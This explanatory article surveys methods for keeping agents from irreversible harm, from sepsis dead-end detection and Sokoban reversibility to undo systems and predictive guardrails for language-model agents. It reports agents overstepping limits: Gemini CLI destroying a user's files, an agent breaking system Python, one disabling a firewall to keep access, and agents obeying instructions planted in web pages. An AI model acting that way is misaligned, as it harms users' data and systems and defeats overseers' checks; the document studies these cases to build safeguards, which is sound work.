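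In *Raising High Risk-aware in Hemodynamic Treatment with Reinforcement Learning for Septic Shock*, Yang, Li and colleagues applied the method to 7,792 patients with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, and found this pattern. Patients who died had received higher doses of both fluids and vasopressors, which the researchers attributed to these patients' "complex conditions". The system flagged 8.3% of those patients' treatments 24 hours before death, and 0.7% of survivors' treatments. This is similar to the original result, but it is not an independent check, because the data came from the same hospital and partly from the same years, and the researchers adjusted their thresholds on the test patients.

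Rare treatments are another difficulty. Only 28.9% of the original patients ever received a vasopressor, although most of the 25 treatments include one, and the training data contained only 1,509 deaths. The records must therefore contain very few examples of many combinations of treatment and condition.

The outcome is also partly a human decision, because some patients died after doctors withdrew life support. Fatemi and colleagues count a patient as dead from the last record, which may be hours or days before biological death. They print notes from the records of three patients who died and say the notes confirm that dead-ends exist. In all three, the staff or family discuss moving to comfort care only. The notes show that people had begun to think recovery unlikely, but not that no treatment could have worked. If doctors usually withdraw support from patients in a certain condition, that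 condition will look like a dead-end in the data even if some of those patients could have survived.

### A more cautious version

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make the warnings earlier. Their method estimates the full distribution of outcomes after each treatment and averages only the worst fraction α, which the user chooses (α = 0.1 means the worst tenth).

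In theory, this does the same thing as a stricter threshold. Every outcome counts as either −1 or 0, so if the true probability of death is *p*, the average over the worst fraction α is

$$-\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p}{\alpha}\right\}$$

With α = 0.1 and an alarm at −0.5, a treatment counts as dangerous once its probability of death reaches 5%. The method still ranks treatments in the same order, except for ties among the most dangerous ones.

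The new method was nevertheless better than the original at distinguishing survivors from patients who died. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.79 against the original's 0.66, which is the 20% improvement the paper reports. Much of this may come from a change in training that makes the network predict worse outcomes for treatments the records rarely contain. The change alone raised the original's score to 0.77, which suggests that the original had underestimated the risk of untested treatments. Applying the change too strongly made the new method perform worse than the original.

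Killian and colleagues also counted how many patients each method never flagged, in a test group of 167 patients who died and 1,070 who survived:

| Method | Patients who died without a flag | Survivors flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59% | 11% |
| New, α = 1 | 42% | 16% |
| New, α = 0.5 | 23% | 34% |
| New, α = 0.1 | 9% | 70% |
| New, α = 0.05 | 5% | 80% |

The original method missed more than half of the deaths. With α = 0.1, the new one missed few, but about five out of six flagged patients survived. Since these patients survived, they can't have been in a dead-end, but some may have been in real danger before doctors saved them, so the flags may still have been useful as warnings.

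The new method also raised its flags about 10 hours earlier on average. The extra time could be valuable if staff can act on it, but they might learn to ignore an alarm that goes off for most survivors.

Neither group tested its warnings on patients in care. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims and say the method is not ready for immediate use in real settings. Microsoft states that nobody had studied how the original warnings affect clinicians' care or patients' outcomes. Killian and colleagues mentioned work in progress with clinicians, but no trial of the warnings seems to have followed. Only a trial comparing patients treated with and without the warnings could show whether they save lives.

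Research on sepsis treatment still relies on past patient records. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its simulated sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) adds artificial data to compensate for limited coverage of rare but critical treatments. Artificial data can balance a training set, but it can't show how real patients would respond to treatments they never received.

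### The need for recorded failures

Fatemi and colleagues point out that the data for this method only have to mark deaths and recoveries. The algorithm identifies the dead-ends from those outcomes, so nobody has to label them. No overseer has to recognise the triggering action either, but the catastrophe must already have happened often enough for the algorithm to learn from it.

Killian and colleagues measured how much the number of failures matters by training both methods on smaller samples. With 10% of the training data, which contained about 63 deaths, the original method's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54, barely better than guessing, and the new method's fell from 0.79 to 0.68.

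An algorithm can't learn anything about the danger from records that contain no deaths, because every reward is 0. If its estimates start at 0, they will never change, and it will rate every treatment as perfectly safe. Starting them at −1 would instead make every untried treatment look fatal, including those that might save the patient.

If a catastrophe has never occurred, a designer could treat a milder event, such as a near miss, as the failure, and the algorithm could trace that event back to earlier actions in the same way. But the designer would already have to know that the milder event leads towards the catastrophe, and couldn't learn this from records that contain no catastrophe.

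## Irreversible moves, blocked in Sokoban and undone in software

Learning dead-ends from hospital records requires data on many deaths, but a check for irreversible actions requires none because it works without any description of the harm. The puzzle game Sokoban shows how such a check could help. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. If the corner isn't a marked square, the player has lost, but may go on moving the other boxes for a long time before noticing. A one-step blocker that recognises only failed levels would allow the push into the corner, while one that blocks irreversible moves would refuse it.

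The same reasoning applies outside Sokoban. If transitions are deterministic and the catastrophe is permanent, every triggering action is irreversible. If the agent could return from a dead-end state to the safe state it had just left, it could still avoid the catastrophe, so the state wouldn't be a dead end. A blocker that refused every irreversible action would therefore stop every triggering action, however long the delay. On the raft, it would allow paddling between cells 0, 1 and 2 and refuse the move into cell 3, even if its designer didn't know about the waterfall.

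Such a blocker would also refuse harmless actions that happen to be irreversible, and it needs some way of telling which actions those are.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability with which any policy could bring the agent back to the state it left. With a limit of *K* steps, this is

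$$\phi_K(s,a) = \sup_{\pi}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{back in } s \text{ within } K \text{ steps} \mid \text{action } a \text{ in } s)$$

Without the limit, an action is reversible if the value is 1 and irreversible if it is 0. Calculating the value directly would require searching for a way back after every action, and the way back can be long. In one of the paper's Sokoban examples, the player can undo a seemingly final push against a wall by pushing the box sideways, walking around it, pushing it down and returning to the start. This takes at least 17 moves.

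Grinsztajn and colleagues replace this search with the easier problem of predicting which of two observations from the same run came first. If observations of a box in the open always come before observations of it in the corner, the change is probably irreversible. If both orders are equally common, the agent can evidently go back and forth. The training data need no human labels because a recording already contains the order. The researchers take pairs of observations at most *w* steps apart, shuffle each pair at random, and train a neural network to predict whether the pair is still in its original order.

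Let $\bar\phi_\pi(s,a)$ be the average probability that *s* comes later than the state that follows action *a*, when the agent uses policy π. The researchers prove that

$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) \ge \frac{\phi_\pi(s,a)}{2}$$

where $\phi_\pi(s,a)$ is the chance that the agent returns to *s* under that policy. An action that the agent always reverses therefore scores at least 0.5. A score of 0.05 means that the agent gets back at most 10% of the time.

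A low score shows that the agent rarely goes back, but it may still be able to. A player choosing at random among four moves would follow a particular 17-move route about once in 17 billion attempts. And if an agent always visits one place before another out of habit, the network may learn that the trip is one-way. To avoid this, Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on the agent's policy changing during training and staying partly random. *Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that the fixed window *w* hides longer return routes, and that a single threshold for a whole environment is too coarse.

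### Penalties in Sokoban, blocking in simpler tasks

The estimates can serve as a penalty or as a blocker. The penalty lowers the reward whenever the agent makes a change that looks irreversible. The blocker rejects any action that scores below a threshold and makes the agent choose again.

In Sokoban, Grinsztajn and colleagues used only the penalty. A strict blocker could make some levels impossible, because the player may have to push a box against a wall to get it onto its marked square. An agent with a penalty can still make that push if the reward is large enough.

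The agent was a standard reinforcement learner, trained on 1,000 levels with four boxes each. It learned better with the penalty than without it, and with the penalty it came to solve all the levels consistently. The reversibility estimates were also close to the truth, although irreversible moves were rare. Since the agent had trained on these levels, the result is weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar ones. The penalty also gave no protection early in training, when the network had not yet learned which moves were irreversible.

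The researchers tested the blocker on two simpler tasks. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained the network on random play, in which the pole fell after 20 steps on average, and then let the blocker filter the actions of an agent that still chose at random. With a suitable threshold, the pole stayed up seemingly indefinitely, in episodes of up to 50,000 steps. Two agents trained for the task without a blocker reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The blocker had learned that when the pole leans left, moving the cart left makes it easier to get the pole upright again, although it had no information about falling poles as such.

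In the other task, Turf, the agent can either cross a lawn, where each step permanently turns the grass brown, or take a stone path around it. With a blocker trained on random walks, the agent learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, but it learned more slowly than an agent without a blocker. The random walks must have spoiled some grass, so the method needs somewhere to practise where the damage doesn't matter.

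The blocker's threshold in Turf was 0.2. An action that did permanent damage half the time and otherwise led straight back could score 0.25, so the blocker would allow it. That didn't matter in Turf, where stepping on grass always spoils it, but in a less predictable environment the blocker could allow a risky action.

### A reset policy that must approve each action

An action may be reversible in principle even though the agent has no idea how to reverse it. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, judge actions by what the agent has learned to undo. They train a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return to the starting conditions. Before a forward action takes effect, the system checks the reset policy's value estimate and allows the action only if

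$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

If the reset policy earns 1 for returning to the starting point and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ estimates the probability that it will return after action *a*. When this estimate is too low, the system discards the action and immediately hands control to the reset policy. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the check, so the agent gradually explores further from the starting point.

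The purpose was to save human labour. A robot that pushes an object out of its own reach has to wait until someone puts it back, so the researchers counted these manual resets in simulated tasks. In a task where an arm pushes a puck to a target, the system matched the final reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many and earned a substantially higher reward, perhaps because it spent less time stuck at the bottom. In both tasks, lowering $Q_{\min}$ increased the number of manual resets, which supports the claim that the check prevented them. Each result is the median of the runs that solved the task, which in most experiments was all five.

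The value estimates are least reliable in states the agent has never visited. The researchers therefore trained 20 separate estimates and, in most experiments, stopped the agent if any of them fell below the threshold. In the pushing task, a system with a single estimate failed to learn and still needed many manual resets.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. So it can work without a forecast of the harm, but only after getting stuck a few times. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts as no worse than pushing a block out of the robot's workspace.

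### Harmless irreversible actions and harmful reversible ones

Refusing all irreversible actions would make many ordinary tasks impossible. An assistant could draft a letter, for example, but not post it. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the agent can return from at least one of the best outcomes. In one of their small grid worlds, the agent could finish at either of two goals, and the reset policy kept it away from the one that would trap it. If that had been the only goal, the reset policy would have stopped the agent from finishing. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that irreversibility can even remove a risk permanently, as when someone shreds a list of old passwords.

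Taken literally, almost every action in the real world is irreversible, because clocks advance and batteries drain, so a designer has to choose which differences count. Eysenbach and colleagues counted the cheetah as reset if it scored well enough on a measure that combined standing upright with being near its starting point. A cheetah that had trampled a flower bed on the way would still count as reset. Choosing which differences count requires some of the knowledge of harm that the method was supposed to do without.

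An irreversibility check would also miss some harms. A Pong paddle can enter the Catastrophe Zone and move out again, so the check would allow it to enter, even though the goal was to keep it out. Some permanent harms also come from steps that were each reversible at the time. For example, an agent might turn off a server's nightly backup to speed up another job. The action passes the check because the agent could turn the backup on again at any moment. If the disk fails a week later, the data are permanently lost.

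Turning off the backup counts as reversible under the definition, which assumes the best possible attempt to go back. The minimum catastrophe probability relies on the same kind of assumption, but in this example nobody tried to go back. Running a reset policy after every task, as in *Leave no Trace*, would help here if the starting conditions it restored included the backup setting.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

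In software, a designer can often make a harmful action reversible instead of trying to recognise it. An incident in July 2025 shows why that can be safer. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at a cybersecurity firm according to Slashdot, asked Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move files from some coding experiments into a new folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the agent reportedly misinterpreted a failed command to create the folder and carried on as if the folder existed.

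According to Gupta's technical analysis, summarised in an AI Incident Database article, the Windows move command renames a file if the destination doesn't exist. The first file therefore took the name meant for the folder. Each later file took the same name and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left.

This explanation comes from Gupta's own account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. The agent's message that creating the folder had "likely failed silently" was its own guess.

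On this account, the failed command destroyed nothing and the first move only renamed a file, so the second move was the first irreversible action. A one-step blocker that knew the folder was missing could have refused the second move because it would immediately destroy a file. But a blocker that judged the command by its intended effect would have allowed it, because moving a file into a folder is normally easy to reverse.

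When Gupta asked the agent to revert its actions, it tried to recover the files from the folder that had never existed, relying on the same false belief that had led to the mistake. Gupta could have restored the files from a copy made before the first move, whatever the agent believed.

### Reverse commands and saved versions

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) build both kinds of undo into a runtime, the software that carries out the actions a language model proposes. They argue that people often find it much easier to judge an action's result than to check the action beforehand. Checking afterwards is acceptable only if people can reverse a bad result or limit the damage.

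GoEX can have the language model write a reverse command that cancels an action. It can test the action and its reverse on a copy of the files, or on a stripped-down copy of the database, in an isolated container. For calls to online services, it records which reverse commands worked. This approach uses few resources and doesn't make other users wait, but the reverse command may be wrong. Patil and colleagues point out that a command to delete Slack messages doesn't by itself reverse sending one, because the agent may also have to specify how many to delete. In Gupta's case, the obvious reverse command was to move each file back, and it would have passed a test on a copy where the folder existed.

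The alternative is to save the earlier state. For files, GoEX uses the version-control program Git to save a snapshot of their contents. For databases, it uses a transaction, a group of changes that stays provisional until the user commits it, so the user can check the result first and roll everything back if it is wrong. Unlike reverse commands, this guarantees that uncommitted changes can be undone, but it slows the database down and can leave other users waiting. Git tracks only the directory where someone has set it up, so GoEX confines the agent's file commands to that directory.

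Some services don't give the runtime enough control to save their state. For Gmail, Patil and colleagues suggest that the runtime keep a local copy of each email before deleting it. They describe these designs but don't measure how often an undo succeeds.

### Undoing failed repairs in STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measured how much undo helps. STRATUS is a group of language-model agents that repairs faults in cloud services without human intervention. Its repairs can make a fault worse, so it treats each repair plan, of up to 20 commands, as a transaction:

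1. It records the state of the system.
2. It runs the commands.
3. It compares the severity of the fault before and after.
4. It keeps the changes if the severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes them all.

The severity of a state is

$$\mu(s) = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of violated service agreements and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe.

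Checking severity only at the end of a plan allows repairs that temporarily raise it. In one of the paper's illustrations, STRATUS takes a machine out of service and moves its work elsewhere, and the severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9. A check on each command that refused any increase would stop this repair at the first command. In another, a plan installs faulty software, the severity rises from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

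STRATUS saves each object's state before changing it, and undoes changes by restoring the objects in reverse order. It rejects destructive commands that it can't undo, or converts them into ones it can. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead, delaying the deletion as a desktop computer's recycle bin does.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures:

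| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 s | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s | $0.16 |

Retrying helped little unless the system first undid the failed attempt, which suggests that failed repairs often left the service harder to fix. The best competing agent solved 6 of the 13 problems. The exact figures are uncertain with so few problems, but the difference between nine and three is large.

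On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. This result is less convincing because in eight problems STRATUS took advantage of the simulated fault disappearing when it restarted the failing components. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work in reality.

The STRATUS paper also proves that the severity after each completed transaction never exceeds its starting level. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. It doesn't limit the severity during a transaction. If a failed plan doubles the severity for ten minutes before STRATUS undoes it, customers still have ten minutes of worse service.

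The guarantee also doesn't protect against harm that appears after the commit. Suppose a repair clears every alert but leaves a program slowly filling a disk, which will crash the service the next day. STRATUS keeps the repair because the severity has fallen. The one-step blocker fails in the same way, but STRATUS checks a plan of up to 20 commands instead of a single action.

### What nobody can undo

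An undo restores only what the system controls. Deleting a message from a chat channel doesn't make the people who read it forget what it said. The same is true of a leaked password or medical record. An agent may disclose such information through several ordinary steps without ever sending an obvious message. Chen and colleagues list external interactions among the cases where perfect undo remains difficult.

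*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes a theory that grades every action as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. An action is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. It is compensable if a later action can make up for it without restoring the original state, as a refund makes up for a wrong charge. Changing a leaked password compensates for the leak if nobody has used the old password yet, but no similar action compensates for leaking a medical record.

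Where undo is impossible, Patil and colleagues instead limit in advance the damage an agent can do. A user can let an agent read email but not send it. GoEX also gives the agent credentials only for services that the user's request mentions, so an agent asked to send a Slack message has no access to the user's bank, though it can still send the wrong message.

A delay can also help with messages, if it comes before the message is sent. Software that holds an outgoing email for ten minutes gives the user that long to cancel it. This is a staged commit, and the software can't roll back the email after sending it.

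Many tasks mix several kinds of action. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits local files, adds records to a database and calls a web service, each of which has its own form of versioning or none. The paper proposes tagging everything an agent does in a task with an identifier, so that the system can find and revert all of it, using snapshots where they exist and compensating actions elsewhere. When several agents change the same data, reverting one agent's work must not undo another's. STRATUS avoids this problem by letting only one agent make changes at a time.

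### An undo window must outlast the time to detection

Delayed deletion moves the point of no return later without removing it. If a recycle bin keeps files for 30 days, deleting a file is no longer the triggering action, because the file becomes unrecoverable only when the 30 days are up. Let *W* be the length of this undo window, *D* the time until someone notices the mistake and *R* the time needed to restore the file. The undo works only if

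$$D + R \le W$$

Suppose an agent deletes accounts in March and nobody tries to open them until December. A bin that keeps deleted items for 30 days is then no better than immediate deletion. Snapshots have the same limit. If a company keeps only the last seven daily copies of a database and discovers the damage ten days after an agent corrupts it, all seven copies contain the corruption.

The average time to detection is a poor guide to how long the window should be. Suppose mistakes take ten days to notice on average, and each unnoticed mistake has the same chance of being caught every day. About half of the mistakes would go unnoticed through a seven-day window, more than a third through a ten-day window, and about 5% through a 30-day window.

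Users of coding agents have reported cases where there was almost no time to undo a deletion. In *CRITICAL BUG*, an unverified post on a Google developer forum, a user describes an agent that deleted personal folders from the command prompt, which bypassed the Recycle Bin. The agent then advised turning the computer off immediately, before Windows could overwrite the deleted files. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a blog post by the software company Docker, describes a Mac user who tried to recover deleted files after their disk space had already been filled with zeros.

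A longer undo window takes more storage, and undoing a change late is more disruptive. Patil and colleagues warn that when feedback is slow, further changes may build on the mistake. Restoring a month-old snapshot removes the error along with a month of good work, unless someone can separate the two.

The agent also must not be able to end the recovery window early. If it can empty the recycle bin or delete the snapshots, it might do so just to free up space. A designer who relies on delayed deletion therefore still needs to block those few commands.

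## Computer-use agents whose guardrails predict consequences

A change to a computer can be hard to undo even when it deletes nothing. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) describes a case observed with a computer-use agent, a language model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agent is asked to get a Python project running. The safe approach is to create a virtual environment, which gives one project its own version of Python, but the project's requirements don't mention one. So the agent changes the Python version that the whole system uses. The project now runs, but package managers and critical services that relied on the old version break. Repairing this can require reinstalling the system.

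A guardrail checks the actions a language-model agent proposes, much as a blocker checks a game-playing agent's moves. Chen and colleagues call a guardrail reactive if it judges an action by the present situation, and predictive if it forecasts what the action will lead to. A reactive guardrail would probably approve the new Python version, because it solves the immediate problem and nothing on the screen looks dangerous. It would refuse only if someone had written a rule against changing the system's Python, just as a "refuse" label on the move from cell 2 to cell 3 would save the raft. Researchers build predictive guardrails to catch harms that nobody thought to write a rule against.

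### How SafePred checks an action

SafePred gets its forecasts from a world model, which here is a language model with a long prompt. For each action the agent proposes, the world model receives:

- a text description of the current screen,
- the proposed action,
- the user's task,
- a list of safety policies,
- the agent's most recent steps,
- the agent's current plan.

The world model then writes two forecasts in ordinary language. The short-term forecast describes how the screen will change, such as a password prompt appearing. The long-term forecast describes whether the action will bring the task closer to completion, create an obstacle that may be permanent, or depart from what the user asked for.

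Next, the world model compares the forecasts with the safety policies and lists any violations. SafePred turns these into a risk score and blocks the action if the score is above 0.7. The agent then receives the world model's explanation of what would have gone wrong and what to try instead. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

In one published case, the agent had written a script and was about to run it with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the password prompt, and the action scored 0.8. After receiving the advice, the agent waited at the prompt for the user to enter the real password.

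Chen and colleagues ask the world model about long-term effects directly, instead of having it simulate the computer one step at a time, as some Atari shields do with the game. They argue that errors in each simulated screen would carry over into the next, and that new dangers can appear at any step, for example when the agent opens a web page where an attacker has planted instructions. In the Python example, the world model only has to identify that system services may depend on the old version, not which service will fail first or when.

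This removes the lookahead horizon, so the check can cover harm at any delay. Its coverage depends instead on the information available to the language model. Warnings about changing a system's Python are common online, so the model's training data probably included them. The data is much less likely to have included the fact that one company's billing program needs an old library. The agent's earlier steps might reveal such a dependency, but in the experiments the world model received at most the last seven steps.

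Specific policies can't cover every long-term harm, so SafePred adds a general one that requires each action to contribute to the user's task. This policy also catches behaviour that is merely unproductive. In another published case, an agent kept clicking "Edit bookmark" without making progress. The click scored 0.8, the same as an email that an agent was about to send to a stranger because of an instruction in a document, so the score is a poor guide to how bad the outcome would be.

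### Three more compliant tasks out of 44

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on an agent running GPT-4o, with Qwen3-Max as the world model. The largest improvement came on WASP, a set of web tasks in which attackers have planted instructions in the pages the agent reads. Without a guardrail, the agent complied with the safety policies in 54.8% of tasks and completed 63.1%. With SafePred, both figures were 97.6%. With HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail that also gives the agent feedback, compliance was 92.9% and completion was 76.2%. But Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks, so these results don't show whether forecasting helps prevent delayed harm.

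The evidence on delay comes from 100 desktop tasks in another benchmark, OS-Harm. Chen and colleagues classed a task as long-term if, for example, a bad action would make later problems harder to detect or create a security weakness that isn't visible at first. Their appendix lists 44 long-term tasks, which are 22 tasks in two versions each. Converting the published percentages into numbers of tasks gives:

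| Guardrail | Long-term: complied (of 44) | Long-term: completed | Short-term: complied (of 56) | Short-term: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 | 46 | 12 |
| Generic safety prompt | 44 | 1 | 51 | 15 |
| Policies in the prompt | 41 | 8 | 51 | 9 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 | 3 | 52 | 21 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 | 55 | 24 |

The figure of 11 completed long-term tasks for SafePred corrects the paper, which reports a 35.0% success rate on the 44 long-term tasks. That rate would mean 15.4 completed tasks, which is impossible, and the same 35.0% appears elsewhere as the rate for all 100 tasks. SafePred completed 35 tasks in total, 24 of them short-term, which leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25.0%. In every other row, the long-term and short-term counts add up to the published totals.

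On the long-term tasks, SafePred raised compliance from 41 tasks to all 44 and completion from 10 to 11. If the guardrail had no effect and each of the three failures was equally likely to occur in either run, there would be a one-in-eight chance of all three occurring in the unguarded run. With a generic safety prompt, the agent also complied on every task but completed only one, so SafePred's advantage over the prompt is that it achieved full compliance without reducing completion.

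The same mix-up seems to affect the test that removed one component at a time. The row for the complete system gives 99.0% compliance and 35.0% success, which are the figures for all 100 tasks, while the other rows match whole numbers of tasks out of 44. With this corrected, removing the long-term forecast lowers compliance from 44 tasks to 41 and completion from 11 to 10, the same results as with no guardrail. This fits the idea that the guardrail's benefit comes from the long-term forecast, but the difference is very small. Removing the advice on individual steps leaves compliance at 44 and lowers completion to 7.

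A language model judged both compliance and completion on OS-Harm, which makes such small differences even less certain. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test whether individual actions comply with a policy, and rarely represent delayed harm. In one of their own case studies, an agent fixing a security flaw was about to type new code over the old, which would have left a syntax error in the file. The paper presents this as a long-term risk, but a check on the immediate result could have caught it.

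Even on WASP, SafePred's advantage may come less from better detection than from the advice the agent receives after SafePred blocks an action. When several guardrails labeled individual actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. That difference of about one percentage point is unlikely to explain a 21-point difference in completed tasks.

SafePred tripled the average time per task and nearly doubled the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), from about 133,000 to 248,000. Chen and colleagues also trained a much smaller world model on forecasts by larger ones. With this model, the agent complied in 94 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks and completed 23. Without a guardrail, it complied in 87 and completed 22. But the training forecasts also came from OS-Harm, so the small model might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

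### ProbGuard and the agent's habits

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first published as Pro2Guard, calculates a probability from records of the agent's past behaviour, whereas SafePred's risk score isn't a probability.

In one ProbGuard example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An engineer first chooses the facts that matter for this rule: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of these facts is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often the robot moved from each state to each of the others. The robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 recorded steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, so the estimated probability of that transition is about 17%.

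The result is a Markov chain. Its transition probabilities already account for how the agent tends to act, so unlike a Markov decision process, it has no separate actions to choose from.

An invented example shows how the chain accounts for delay. When the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, suppose it turns the stove off and finishes 70% of the time, and leaves the room 30% of the time. Once outside, it returns in time with a probability of 60% and stays away too long with a probability of 40%. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the chances that it eventually breaks the rule, starting inside or outside the kitchen. Then

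$$p_{\text{in}} = 0.3\,p_{\text{out}}, \qquad p_{\text{out}} = 0.4 + 0.6\,p_{\text{in}}$$

which gives about 0.15 for $p_{\text{in}}$ and 0.49 for $p_{\text{out}}$. The equations cover any number of trips in and out of the kitchen, so ProbGuard doesn't need a lookahead horizon.

ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it would intervene while the robot was still in the kitchen, where that probability is 85%. With a threshold of 70%, it would wait until the robot had left.

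These numbers differ from the minimum catastrophe probability, which is zero in both states because the robot could still turn the stove off in time. Like the Atari shield with sampled futures, ProbGuard assumes that the agent will keep acting as it usually does, so it can warn well before the triggering action but may also interrupt needlessly.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested two responses to a warning on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. ProbGuard either stopped the task or added a description of the risk to the agent's prompt:

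| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Add a warning | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the task | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop the task | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the task | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the task | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but about 87% of runs then ended with neither an accident nor a completed task. Adding a warning reduced unsafe runs by about two-thirds and preserved most of the completed tasks, because the agent could change course and continue.

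The researchers also tested ProbGuard on simulated drives with Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 70%, warnings came up to 38.7 seconds before a collision or traffic violation, but the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100%. Lowering the threshold to 50% still left a false-alarm rate of 75%. A threshold of 30% produced no false alarms, but one warning came only 0.34 seconds before a collision. In that time, the braking car from the earlier example would slow by less than 3 m/s.

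Another weakness is that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 recorded runs per task. They calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving scenarios, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks, to be 95% confident that an estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth.

More runs wouldn't help if the chosen facts left out something important, and the researchers note that a coarse description can miss delayed effects. In the Python example, suppose the chain records only whether the project runs and whether the services are up. Just after the agent changes the version, the project runs and the services are still up. To detect the danger, the engineer would have to include the system's Python version among the facts, which means already suspecting that it matters.

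### Longer histories and fewer tools

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for which SafePred's seven-step history would be too short. An agent sets up graphics software that needs an old driver. In a later task, it plans to install a newer driver to train a machine-learning model, which would break the earlier setup. The guardrail can anticipate this only if it connects the new driver with the earlier task, so JANUS gives it the whole history.

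JANUS also trains a single model to make forecasts and to judge safety from them. The model earns a reward for each forecast:

$$r = (1-\lambda) \times \text{similarity to what happened} + \lambda \times \text{usefulness for the judgement}$$

The two terms have equal weight when λ is 0.5, the setting that worked best. The second term encourages forecasts that include whatever matters for safety, even if they leave out other details.

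Xiong and colleagues tested the guardrail on LPS-Bench, a benchmark of long planning tasks. The guardrail cut the rate of unsafe outcomes from 84.2% to 7.5%. Removing its forecasting raised the rate to 21.1%. Replacing the forecasts with the actual future lowered the rate only from 7.5% to 5.3%, so most of the remaining failures on this benchmark weren't due to poor forecasts.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts to remove dangerous tools before the agent chooses an action. In the paper's example, an agent with an administrator account would turn off a firewall to keep its access. Without the tool for turning off the firewall, the agent opens only the connections it needs. It can keep working, whereas a guardrail that refuses an action may end the task.

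SafeMCP's definition of an unsafe state also includes dead-ends. A state is unsafe if it is a catastrophe or if every available action leads to another unsafe state. (The paper asks for the largest set of states that fits this description, but that is the set of all states. The definition needs the smallest.)

### Optional advice and enforced checks

All these guardrails combine forecasts with other measures that could make an agent safer by themselves, such as blocking actions or making the agent think again. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to find out how much the forecasts contribute. They compared three conditions:

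- **No prediction:** the agent relies on its own judgement.
- **Optional advice:** the agent can ask a world model about an action and is free to ignore the answer.
- **Enforced checks:** a guard consults the world model before the agent's actions take effect. If it blocks an action, the agent gets an explanation and must propose another, which the guard also checks.

The forecasts followed SafePred's method. Each of four language models served as both the agent and its own world model. The tasks included digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report, and simulated household jobs.

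On the digital workflows, the researchers scored safety adherence and task completion out of 100. The adherence score falls when the agent oversteps limits on using tools, accessing data or sharing information.

| Agent | Adherence: no prediction | Adherence: optional advice | Adherence: enforced checks | Completion: no prediction | Completion: optional advice | Completion: enforced checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
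| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

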